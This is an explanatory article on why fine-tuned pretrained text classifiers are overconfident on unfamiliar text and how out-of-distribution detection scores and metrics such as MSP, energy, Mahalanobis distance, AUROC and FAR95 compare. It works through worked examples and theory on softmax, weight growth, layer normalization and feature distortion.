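# Overconfidence and out-of-distribution detection in fine-tuned pretrained language models

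## Overconfidence, unfamiliar text and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than a model's training data. Text classifiers need it because an ordinary classifier assigns every text to one of its classes, with a probability, even when none of the classes applies. A classifier is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than its actual rate of correct answers, or when it gives a high probability to a class for a text that has no correct class.

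Most text classifiers since the late 2010s start from a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned the general patterns of a language from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. These classifiers are accurate, but *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as notorious for overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Do large fine-tuned transformers (the networks behind nearly all current language models) flag unfamiliar text less reliably than small models do, and is fine-tuning the cause?

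There are reasons to expect a large pretrained model to handle unfamiliar text either badly or well. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the predicted probabilities of image classifiers matched their accuracy less closely as the networks grew deeper and wider. But a large pretrained model has information about many more kinds of text than any fine-tuning set contains, which should help it distinguish unusual text from ordinary text.

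### A film-review classifier meets a news article

To build a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, a developer can start with a widely used pretrained transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa. During pretraining, the network learns to fill in missing words across a large corpus, without human labels. BERT's corpus held roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020). After pretraining, the network turns any text into a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers.

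The builder then adds a task head, a small classifier that converts the feature vector into one number, called a logit, for each class. In the simplest head, each logit is a weighted sum of the features. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) used a two-layer head, a common software default. Fine-tuning adjusts the head and the transformer underneath it together, so the features change too. It uses very little text. For example, Chen and colleagues trained on 6,920 examples, averaging 19 tokens each, from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

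The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on text $x$, and $C$ classes,

$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a favourable film review a logit of 6 for positive and 2 for negative. The softmax converts these to a 98.2% probability of positive. If the classifier then gets a news article about a central bank's interest rate decision and produces logits of 2 and −2, the probability of positive is again 98.2%, because with two classes the softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 in both cases. The article isn't a film review, but the classifier has no output for "neither", and its two probabilities must add up to 1.

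A small gap between logits is enough to produce high confidence. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 73%, a difference of 2 gives it 88% and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence errors to softmax's fast-growing exponential. Small increases in the logits change the probabilities a great deal, so the probabilities are rarely even on an unfamiliar input.

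The article counts as OOD because it differs from the fine-tuning data, even though it may well resemble thousands of articles in the pretraining corpus. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses the same definition. This definition is central to the subject because the pretrained network may hold information that distinguishes the article from a film review, and the question is whether that information survives fine-tuning and affects the score.

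### Accuracy, honest probabilities and detection

People often confuse three separate abilities. Generalization is staying accurate when the text changes, calibration is stating probabilities that match the rate of correct answers, and detection is flagging text as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues divide robustness into generalization and detection. They say a model should generalize whenever it can, and should detect an input that belongs to no known class so that it can abstain or hand over to a cautious fallback. It is fine for the film classifier to correctly label a restaurant review "positive", but it should flag the central bank article, which belongs to none of its classes.

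Guo and colleagues explain calibration with an example: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the failure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

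$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose the film classifier labels 100 reviews. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95% and it gets 54 right, which is 90%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 70% and it gets 30 right, which is 75%. Confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points in each bin, so the ECE is 5%. Averaging over all 100 reviews at once would show a gap of only 1 point, because average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 84%. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE uses absolute differences, so it does not establish overconfidence on its own. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, does show the direction of the error. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins; Xiao and colleagues use ten of equal width.

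Calculating ECE requires correct labels, and the central bank article has none. Calibration studies therefore test on new text to which the old classes still apply. Xiao and colleagues, for example, fine-tune on film reviews from IMDb and test on restaurant reviews from Yelp. Their results concern overconfidence in the sense of probabilities above accuracy, but do not cover text for which every answer is wrong.

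Good calibration does not guarantee good detection, because calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores and detection depends on their order. Suppose a classifier is right 94% of the time on both film reviews and restaurant reviews, and gives every text a confidence of 94%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell the two sets apart. A second classifier gives 99% to every film review and 97% to every news article. The 97% is far too high for a news article, but a cut-off at 98% separates the two sets perfectly.

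### Scoring how unfamiliar a text is

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_{c}\, p(y=c \mid x).$$

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) marks the text as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced MSP as a baseline and showed that it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat.

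MSP discards the overall size of the logits, as the film review and the article showed. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The general formula has a temperature constant, set to 1 here. Higher energy means less familiar. The film review with logits 6 and 2 has an energy of −6.02 and the article with 2 and −2 has −2.02, so energy separates two texts that MSP scores the same. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. This sum is −6.02 + 6 for the review and −2.02 + 2 for the article, or about −0.02 for both. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so adding the two cancels most of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Two real images showed the same pattern. The familiar one had a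 confidence of 1.0 and the unfamiliar one 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so whether unfamiliar *texts* get smaller logits has to be tested. Chen and colleagues found that energy was barely better than MSP on text. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, prints the energy formula correctly but says that OOD inputs have lower energy, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' derivation and numbers.

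Other scores bypass the head and use the feature vector, which one can take from the fine-tuned model (fine-tuned features) or from the model as pretraining left it (frozen features). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked with image classifiers and proposed the Mahalanobis distance. One computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and then measures how far the new input's vector $z$ lies from the nearest mean:

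$$D(x) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

The covariance scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text that differs from the class mean by 2 on the first feature gets a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while the same difference on the second gives 16. Lee and colleagues argue for using feature space because the softmax can give high confidence to an abnormal input that lies far from the decision boundary.

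Their method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested image features for this shape and rejected it. They rescale every feature vector to length 1 and use the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z^{*} - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z^{*} = z / \lVert z \rVert_2.$$

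The number $k$ must be chosen; they used 50 for an image set with 10 classes and 200 for one with 100 classes. They report that the distance performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier, so the rescaling matters. To set a threshold without OOD data, one can follow the recipe in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which is to compute the same distance for every familiar example, sort the distances, and choose the value that the desired share, say 95%, falls below.

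Perplexity comes from a different model altogether, one that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

If the language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A high value means that a model fine-tuned on, for example, film reviews gives the text's tokens low probabilities. Without the division by $T$, the score would mostly reflect the text's length, because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added token.

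### AUROC, and two error rates with one name

To compare scores without settling on a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain reading: the chance that a randomly chosen OOD text gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\bigr),$$

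where for MSP the novelty score $s$ is the negative of the confidence. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Here is an invented test of the film classifier.

| Texts | MSP of each text, highest first |
|---|---|
| 20 film reviews (in-distribution) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.58 |
| 20 news articles (OOD) | 1.00, 0.96, 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.76, 0.74, 0.73, 0.71, 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.65, 0.63, 0.61, 0.60, 0.57, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51 |

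The article has the lower confidence in 350 of the 400 possible pairs of a review and an article, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

A deployed detector needs a threshold, however, so papers also report an error rate at a fixed success rate. Two incompatible versions of this measure are called FAR95. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as the share of in-distribution texts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD texts. In the example, 95% of the articles is 19 of 20, so the detector can miss the article at 1.00 but must catch the one at 0.96. It therefore has to flag every text at 0.96 or below, including 15 of the 20 film reviews, which gives a FAR95 of 75%.

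Chen and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution texts. Their FAR95 is the share of OOD texts it accepts at that threshold. To accept 19 of the 20 reviews, the threshold must be 0.81. Three articles score above it (1.00, 0.96 and 0.82), so FAR95 is 15%.

The same classifier, with the same 40 confidences, therefore has a FAR95 of 75% under the false-alarm version and 15% under the missed-text version. They differ because the false-alarm version depends on the most confident OOD texts, while the missed-text version depends on the least confident familiar ones. If the one article at 0.96 were at 0.75 instead, the false-alarm version would drop from 75% to 10% and the missed-text version from 15% to 10%, while the AUROC would rise only from 87.5% to 91%. In a test set of thousands, no single text can change the results this much, but a small group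 of OOD texts with near-certain predictions can, and overconfidence produces such a group.

Lower is better in both versions, and a random score gets 95% in both, not 50%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same whichever group is treated as positive. The missed-text version is closer to practice, since an operator can set its threshold using only familiar text. Uppaal, Sun and Liu and their respective colleagues report this version as FPR95. Lee and colleagues report its complement, the share of OOD inputs caught. In one of their image tests, this share rose from 45.6% with an earlier method to 90.9% with Mahalanobis distance, equivalent to a fall in FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%.

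The same change can also affect AUROC and the 95% error rates by quite different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on an image classifier, the average share of missed OOD images fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline, MSP, by feeding random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which is useless as a probability, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits got even higher confidence. On text, they trained a very small sentiment model, a linear classifier over averaged word vectors with no pretraining, on IMDb film reviews. Its MSP separated those reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was only 75% when a similarly small model learned 15 newsgroup topics and had to flag posts on 5 others. A part-of-speech tagger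 trained on newspaper text reached 80% against tweets but only 61% against blog posts, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. Small models can therefore detect unfamiliar text well with MSP, but how well they did depended a great deal on how the text differed from the training data.

### Background, semantic and cross-task shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) provided the terms for such changes. It describes any text as a combination of semantic features, which are relevant to the label, and background features, which are not. In a film review, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features and "movie" is a background feature.

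Under background shift, the task and its classes stay the same while the style, length, source or topic changes. Arora and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier that goes from IMDb film reviews to GoodReads book reviews, where the words of praise stay much the same but "book" replaces "movie". Under semantic shift, the text comes from the same domain but belongs to a class absent from training, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. Under cross-task shift, the text comes from a dataset built for another task, so both background and meaning change, as when a film-review classifier receives a news article.

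Papers do not agree on the labels, and "semantic shift" is the worst trap.

| Kind of shift | Arora and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Uppaal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | background shift | non-semantic shift | out-of-domain background shift |
| Semantic | semantic shift | semantic shift | same-domain shift |
| Cross-task | task shift (excluded) | cross-task setting | out-of-domain semantic shift |

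A result for "semantic shift" in Uppaal and colleagues' paper thus concerns text from a different dataset, usually for a different task, and most other authors would classify it differently. Some authors borrow the terms "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" from image research, roughly for semantic and cross-task shift respectively. Arora and colleagues leave out cross-task shift because users usually know what a system is for. This reasoning is fair for a person typing to a booking assistant, but less so for a filter that receives whatever an upstream system sends it.

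The division matters because it predicts which scores can work. Arora and colleagues assume that the background features $\phi_b$ are independent of the label and of the semantic features $\phi_s$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y),$$

since $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every label and cancels. The background has dropped out. An ideal classifier's probabilities contain no trace of it, and MSP, which consists of nothing else, cannot detect a pure background shift even in principle. Perplexity depends on every token and has no such blind spot, though for the same reason it picks up a great deal that has nothing to do with the classes.

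They tested the prediction on 14 pairs of English datasets, using MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and perplexity from a GPT-2 model of about the same size, also fine-tuned on the in-distribution text. MSP did better in both tests of semantic shift. When five news categories were treated as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, its AUROC was 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for perplexity. Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 tests of background shift, often by a wide margin. For example, the classifier for SST-2 film reviews was right on 93.8% of its own test set and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. It lost no accuracy on the Yelp reviews, and its MSP was correspondingly poor at telling the two datasets apart, with an AUROC of 57.5%, compared with 98.7% for perplexity.

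By the standard of detection, 57.5% is a failure. The sets could be told apart, since a simple word-count model that had access to the Yelp reviews in training separated them with an AUROC of 99.8%. But an operator who wants correct sentiment labels has little reason to reject a text that the classifier labels correctly. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting a model to the new domain may be a better aim than detection when the shift is mainly one of background. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy often falls under such shifts, and that rejecting the text is sensible where mistakes have serious consequences. The two groups disagree about what a detector is for, and the answer determines whether low scores under background shift count against fine-tuned models.

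Perplexity works poorly on repetitive text because language models can easily predict repeated phrases. When the test texts were sentence pairs padded with "and true is true" five times, its AUROC fell to 19.6%, far below chance.

Background and semantic features are also harder to separate in real text than in theory. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so the topic changes what the sentiment word means. Some standard dataset pairs differ in ways that make detection almost trivial. In Chen and colleagues' data, IMDb reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences average 19, so a detector that only counted words would do well on that pair.

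### What counts as a small model

Comparisons between "large" and "small" models combine three different contrasts, so a claim that large models are worse at detecting unfamiliar text could be true for one contrast and false for another.

Sometimes the small model is one without pretraining, either a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, or an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues compared such models with pretrained transformers and found the transformers better at detection. This kind of comparison changes the architecture, the pretraining and the size all at once. Several of the small models also start from ready-made word vectors, though the network that combines the words is not pretrained. One popular set of vectors, GloVe, was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, far more than the 3 billion used for BERT.

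In other studies the small model is a pretrained model from the same family. BERT, for example, has a base version with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a large version with 335 million. Xiao and colleagues compare base and large versions in five families. Within each family the pretraining task and the size of the corpus stay fixed, which makes this the fairest test of the effect of size. Comparisons across families are less reliable. RoBERTa-large has about as many parameters as BERT-large but was pretrained on ten times as much text, so a difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of size.

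The third kind of small model is a distilled one, which engineers train to reproduce the outputs of a larger model. DistilBERT, for example, is distilled from BERT. Because a distilled model differs from the original in both size and training method, either could explain poor detection of unfamiliar text.

All three contrasts also include only models that now look fairly small. The "large" models in Xiao and colleagues' comparison have at most 350 million parameters, while developers today routinely fine-tune models with billions.

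## Theory: why a fine-tuned classifier can be confident about unfamiliar text

A small gap between logits is enough to produce high confidence. There are five arguments about why unfamiliar text would produce a gap at all, and whether a larger network makes one more likely. Most come from work on image classifiers or on networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, so applying them to a fine-tuned transformer requires some care.

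### Softmax has no output for "none of these"

Suppose a classifier that sorts news into four topics receives a recipe and gives the topics logits of −4, −7, −7 and −7. Four separate yes-or-no classifiers with these logits would give the first topic a probability of 1.8% and each other topic about 0.1%, effectively rejecting the recipe. Softmax gives the first topic 87%, because it uses only the differences between the logits and so ignores how badly every topic fits.

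With $K$ classes, the top probability can't fall below $1/K$, which it reaches when all the logits are equal. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) proves that if nothing is known about the true label outside the training domain, this even split minimises the worst-case penalty there under the standard rules for scoring probabilities. A classifier could therefore use an even split to signal that a text is unfamiliar, but an even split is also correct for an ambiguous familiar text, such as a film review that praises the acting and complains about the plot. Ordinary training also doesn't push the classifier towards an even split on recipes, because the training set contains none.

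This explains how a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar text such as a recipe, but doesn't show that it usually will be. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, depending on the dataset and architecture, so image classifiers must usually be less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Word-counting classifiers and transformers with billions of parameters both lack a "none" output, so its absence is no reason to expect either to do worse than the other.

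### Training raises confidence after accuracy levels off

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With two classes, let $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the other one's. The loss on one example and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope is negative for every $m$, so a larger gap always means a lower loss. Suppose the classifier gets every training example right, which makes every $m$ positive. Doubling all the weights in a linear head doubles every gap. No prediction changes, but the loss falls on every example. Doubling the weights again lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

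For a training review with a gap of 2, the confidence is 88% and the loss is 0.127. Doubling the weights raises the confidence to 98.2% and lowers the loss to 0.018. Doubling them again brings the confidence to 99.97% and the loss to 0.0003. The same weights apply to texts outside the training set, so confidence rises on those too. A news article with an initial gap of 1 goes from 73% confidence to 98.2% after the two doublings.

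Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow when plain gradient descent trains a linear classifier on data that it can separate perfectly. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result about the direction to large constant step sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in these terms: the optimizer mostly increases the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

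The growth is slow. Once the logarithm dominates, going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles the weights, and the next doubling takes 100 million steps. It is still enough to matter in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, far beyond the usual stopping point:

| Epoch (pass through the training data) | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
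| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on new images, but its validation loss more than doubled because it made the remaining mistakes with more confidence. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the error rather than the loss to decide when to stop training. Following this advice helps accuracy but makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports the same pattern in another image network, which reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300 but kept moving training images into the highest of 25 confidence bands.

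Fine-tuning stops long before it gets near the limit the theorem describes, though the slope of the loss has the same sign from the first step. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained for at most five epochs, with early stopping. Their optimizer, AdamW, can also apply weight decay, which counteracts the growth of the weights by shrinking them a little at every step.

Overconfidence of this kind need not harm detection. With two classes, multiplying every logit gap by the same factor preserves the order of the texts by confidence, so the AUROC of MSP doesn't change. With more classes, the order can change. Rounding can also affect AUROC, because texts whose confidence is rounded to exactly 1 can no longer be ranked against each other. In Pearce and colleagues' image experiments, rounding lowered AUROC by less than a point on average.

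However, real training does more than rescale the logits. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that its logits grew during training for both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then trained the same architecture with a loss that depends only on the direction of the logits. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average share of unfamiliar images that MSP wrongly accepted fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. This is good evidence that logit growth can damage detection as well as calibration, at least with ten classes and unfamiliar images from entirely different datasets. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of logit growth, because the new loss also changes what the network learns.

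### The head uses only a few directions of the feature vector

A linear head with two classes computes the gap between its logits as $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is the feature vector and $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. Moving $z$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't change this gap, so it doesn't change the class probabilities. BERT-base produces 768 features, so the probabilities depend on only one direction in feature space and are unaffected by movement in the 767 directions perpendicular to it. With $K$ classes, they depend on at most $K-1$ directions. In a two-layer head, the same limit applies to the input to the last layer.

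A hypothetical film-review classifier has only two features. The first measures praise against complaint. The second measures how closely the vocabulary resembles that of financial news, which hardly varies among film reviews. Positive reviews cluster around (2, 0) and negative ones around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature. The head computes the gap as twice the first feature.

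| Text | Features | Gap between logits | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical positive review | (2, 0) | 4 | 98.2% | 0 |
| Mixed review | (0, 0) | 0 | 50% | 16 |
| News article | (2, 10) | 4 | 98.2% | 400 |
| Upbeat news article | (4, 10) | 8 | 99.97% | 416 |

MSP ranks the mixed review as the most unfamiliar text and the upbeat article as the least. Mahalanobis distance gets both articles right by a wide margin. Liu, Padhy and colleagues describe the general fault, which is that an ordinary output layer bases its confidence on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, while detection requires its distance from the training data.

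Pearce and colleagues argue that, contrary to the example's assumption, deep networks usually don't place unfamiliar inputs far out along the one direction that determines confidence. In their account, a deep network acts as a filter because training gives it features that respond to the distinguishing marks of its classes. An input without those marks produces weak features or odd combinations of them, and therefore small gaps between the class scores. To test this, they trained a network on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and fed it roughly 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence all contained something resembling a digit.

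For text, the filter idea suggests that MSP may detect some shifts and miss others. A report on interest rates that contains no praise or blame should produce weak sentiment features, so MSP has a chance of detecting some cross-task shifts. A book review passes through the filter because it does contain praise or blame, which is consistent with MSP's weakness under background shift. An unfamiliar text will also get a large gap if it contains a spurious cue that the classifier relies on.

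The problem is worse when fine-tuning removes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text from the features. Suppose it shrinks the second feature to zero, so that the first article moves from (2, 10) to (2, 0). The article now has the same features as a typical positive review, so no score computed from those features, including Mahalanobis distance, can separate the two. Liu, Padhy and colleagues call this feature collapse, and conclude that a distance-based output layer isn't enough because the layers below it must also keep different inputs apart.

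Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each fault reduces detection performance. They trained an 18-layer image network, ResNet18, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A score based on the softmax averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. A score based on the estimated density of the training features, which uses every direction, averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. The 7.4 points is an upper estimate, since it also includes any weakness in the density score. But if it is roughly right, the overlap is the larger problem, and using the logits better can't fix it.

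### ReLU networks become certain far from the data

The most quoted theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use the fact that such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

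Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. Unless two classes have identical slopes, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, one class pulls away from the others in proportion to $\alpha$. If the gap is $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 2$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. In the limit it is 100%. Dividing the logits by a constant only delays this.

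The softmax does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the points, every bump fades to zero, so the logits become equal and the softmax gives every class the same probability.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to a fine-tuned transformer, because it requires an input that can be scaled up without limit. A text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a fixed vector for each token, so the input can't be scaled this way. Hein and colleagues themselves say that the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, and Pearce and colleagues extend the objection to text and audio.

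The architecture is different too. Attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different tokens, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the network isn't piecewise linear. Transformers also contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector $h$ from each of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)} + \beta.$$

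Multiplying $h$ by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 20, so the result stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. A normalized vector with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift each entry.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared loss. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit away from the data. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set and every input. Consistent with this, when the paper trained small networks on simple curves, those without layer normalization continued in a straight line beyond the data, while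 those with it levelled off.

A classifier can be very confident even when its logits are bounded. In BERT and RoBERTa, a layer normalization comes just before the head, and with 768 features it produces a vector of length 27.7 (taking $\gamma$ as 1 and $\beta$ as 0). If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has a length of only 0.2, a linear head can reach a logit gap of 5.5, or 99.6% confidence. The two-layer head that Xiao and colleagues used adds another bound by passing its hidden values through tanh, which keeps each one between −1 and 1. But with 768 such values and a weight difference of 0.01 for each, the gap can still reach 7.7 and the confidence 99.95%.

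These bounds also depend on the weights, which cross-entropy training increases. Ziomek and colleagues avoid that problem by using a squared loss with finite targets. They also prove that their guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since some weights that fit the training data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalization. So the theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't carry over to transformers, but it is replaced only by an upper bound that is high enough to allow near-certainty. Neither result gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more overconfident than smaller ones.

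### Fine-tuning from a random head can distort the features

Only one of the five arguments is specifically about pretrained models. A developer normally starts fine-tuning with good features and a head full of random numbers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that adapting both at once damages the features. They study a network with two linear layers,

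$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x,$$

in which the matrix $B$ plays the part of the pretrained transformer and the vector $v$ the part of the head. For a training example with target $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)^2 = 2\,(v^{\top}Bx - y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

Because of the final factor $x^{\top}$, each update changes $B$'s output only for inputs with a component along $x$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in the directions that the training inputs span. The head adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly.

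For example, suppose the true answer in two dimensions is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has found exactly the right feature, $B = (1, 1)$. All the training inputs lie along the first axis. If $B$ is frozen and only the head $v$ is trained, $v$ goes to 1 and the network is right everywhere. If both are trained, with the head starting at 0 and very small steps, $v^2 - B_1^2$ stays constant at −1. Training stops when $v B_1 = 1$, at $v = 0.79$ and $B_1 = 1.27$. The network is then correct for the input (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because $B_2$ is still 1 and $v$ is only 0.79. Stopping earlier would not help, since $v$ is below 1 throughout training.

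Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that some head on top of ideal features gives the right answer everywhere, that the pretrained features are close to ideal, that the training inputs leave many directions uncovered, and that the new inputs extend into those directions. The error of full fine-tuning on the new inputs then stays above a positive bound throughout training. As the pretrained features approach the ideal, the error with frozen features becomes negligible by comparison. On familiar inputs, full fine-tuning has lower error because it can correct faults in the pretrained features.

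As a remedy, they propose training the head first, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the head reaches 1 and the training error is 0, so the second stage changes nothing. They prove that this order gives no error on the new inputs when the features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

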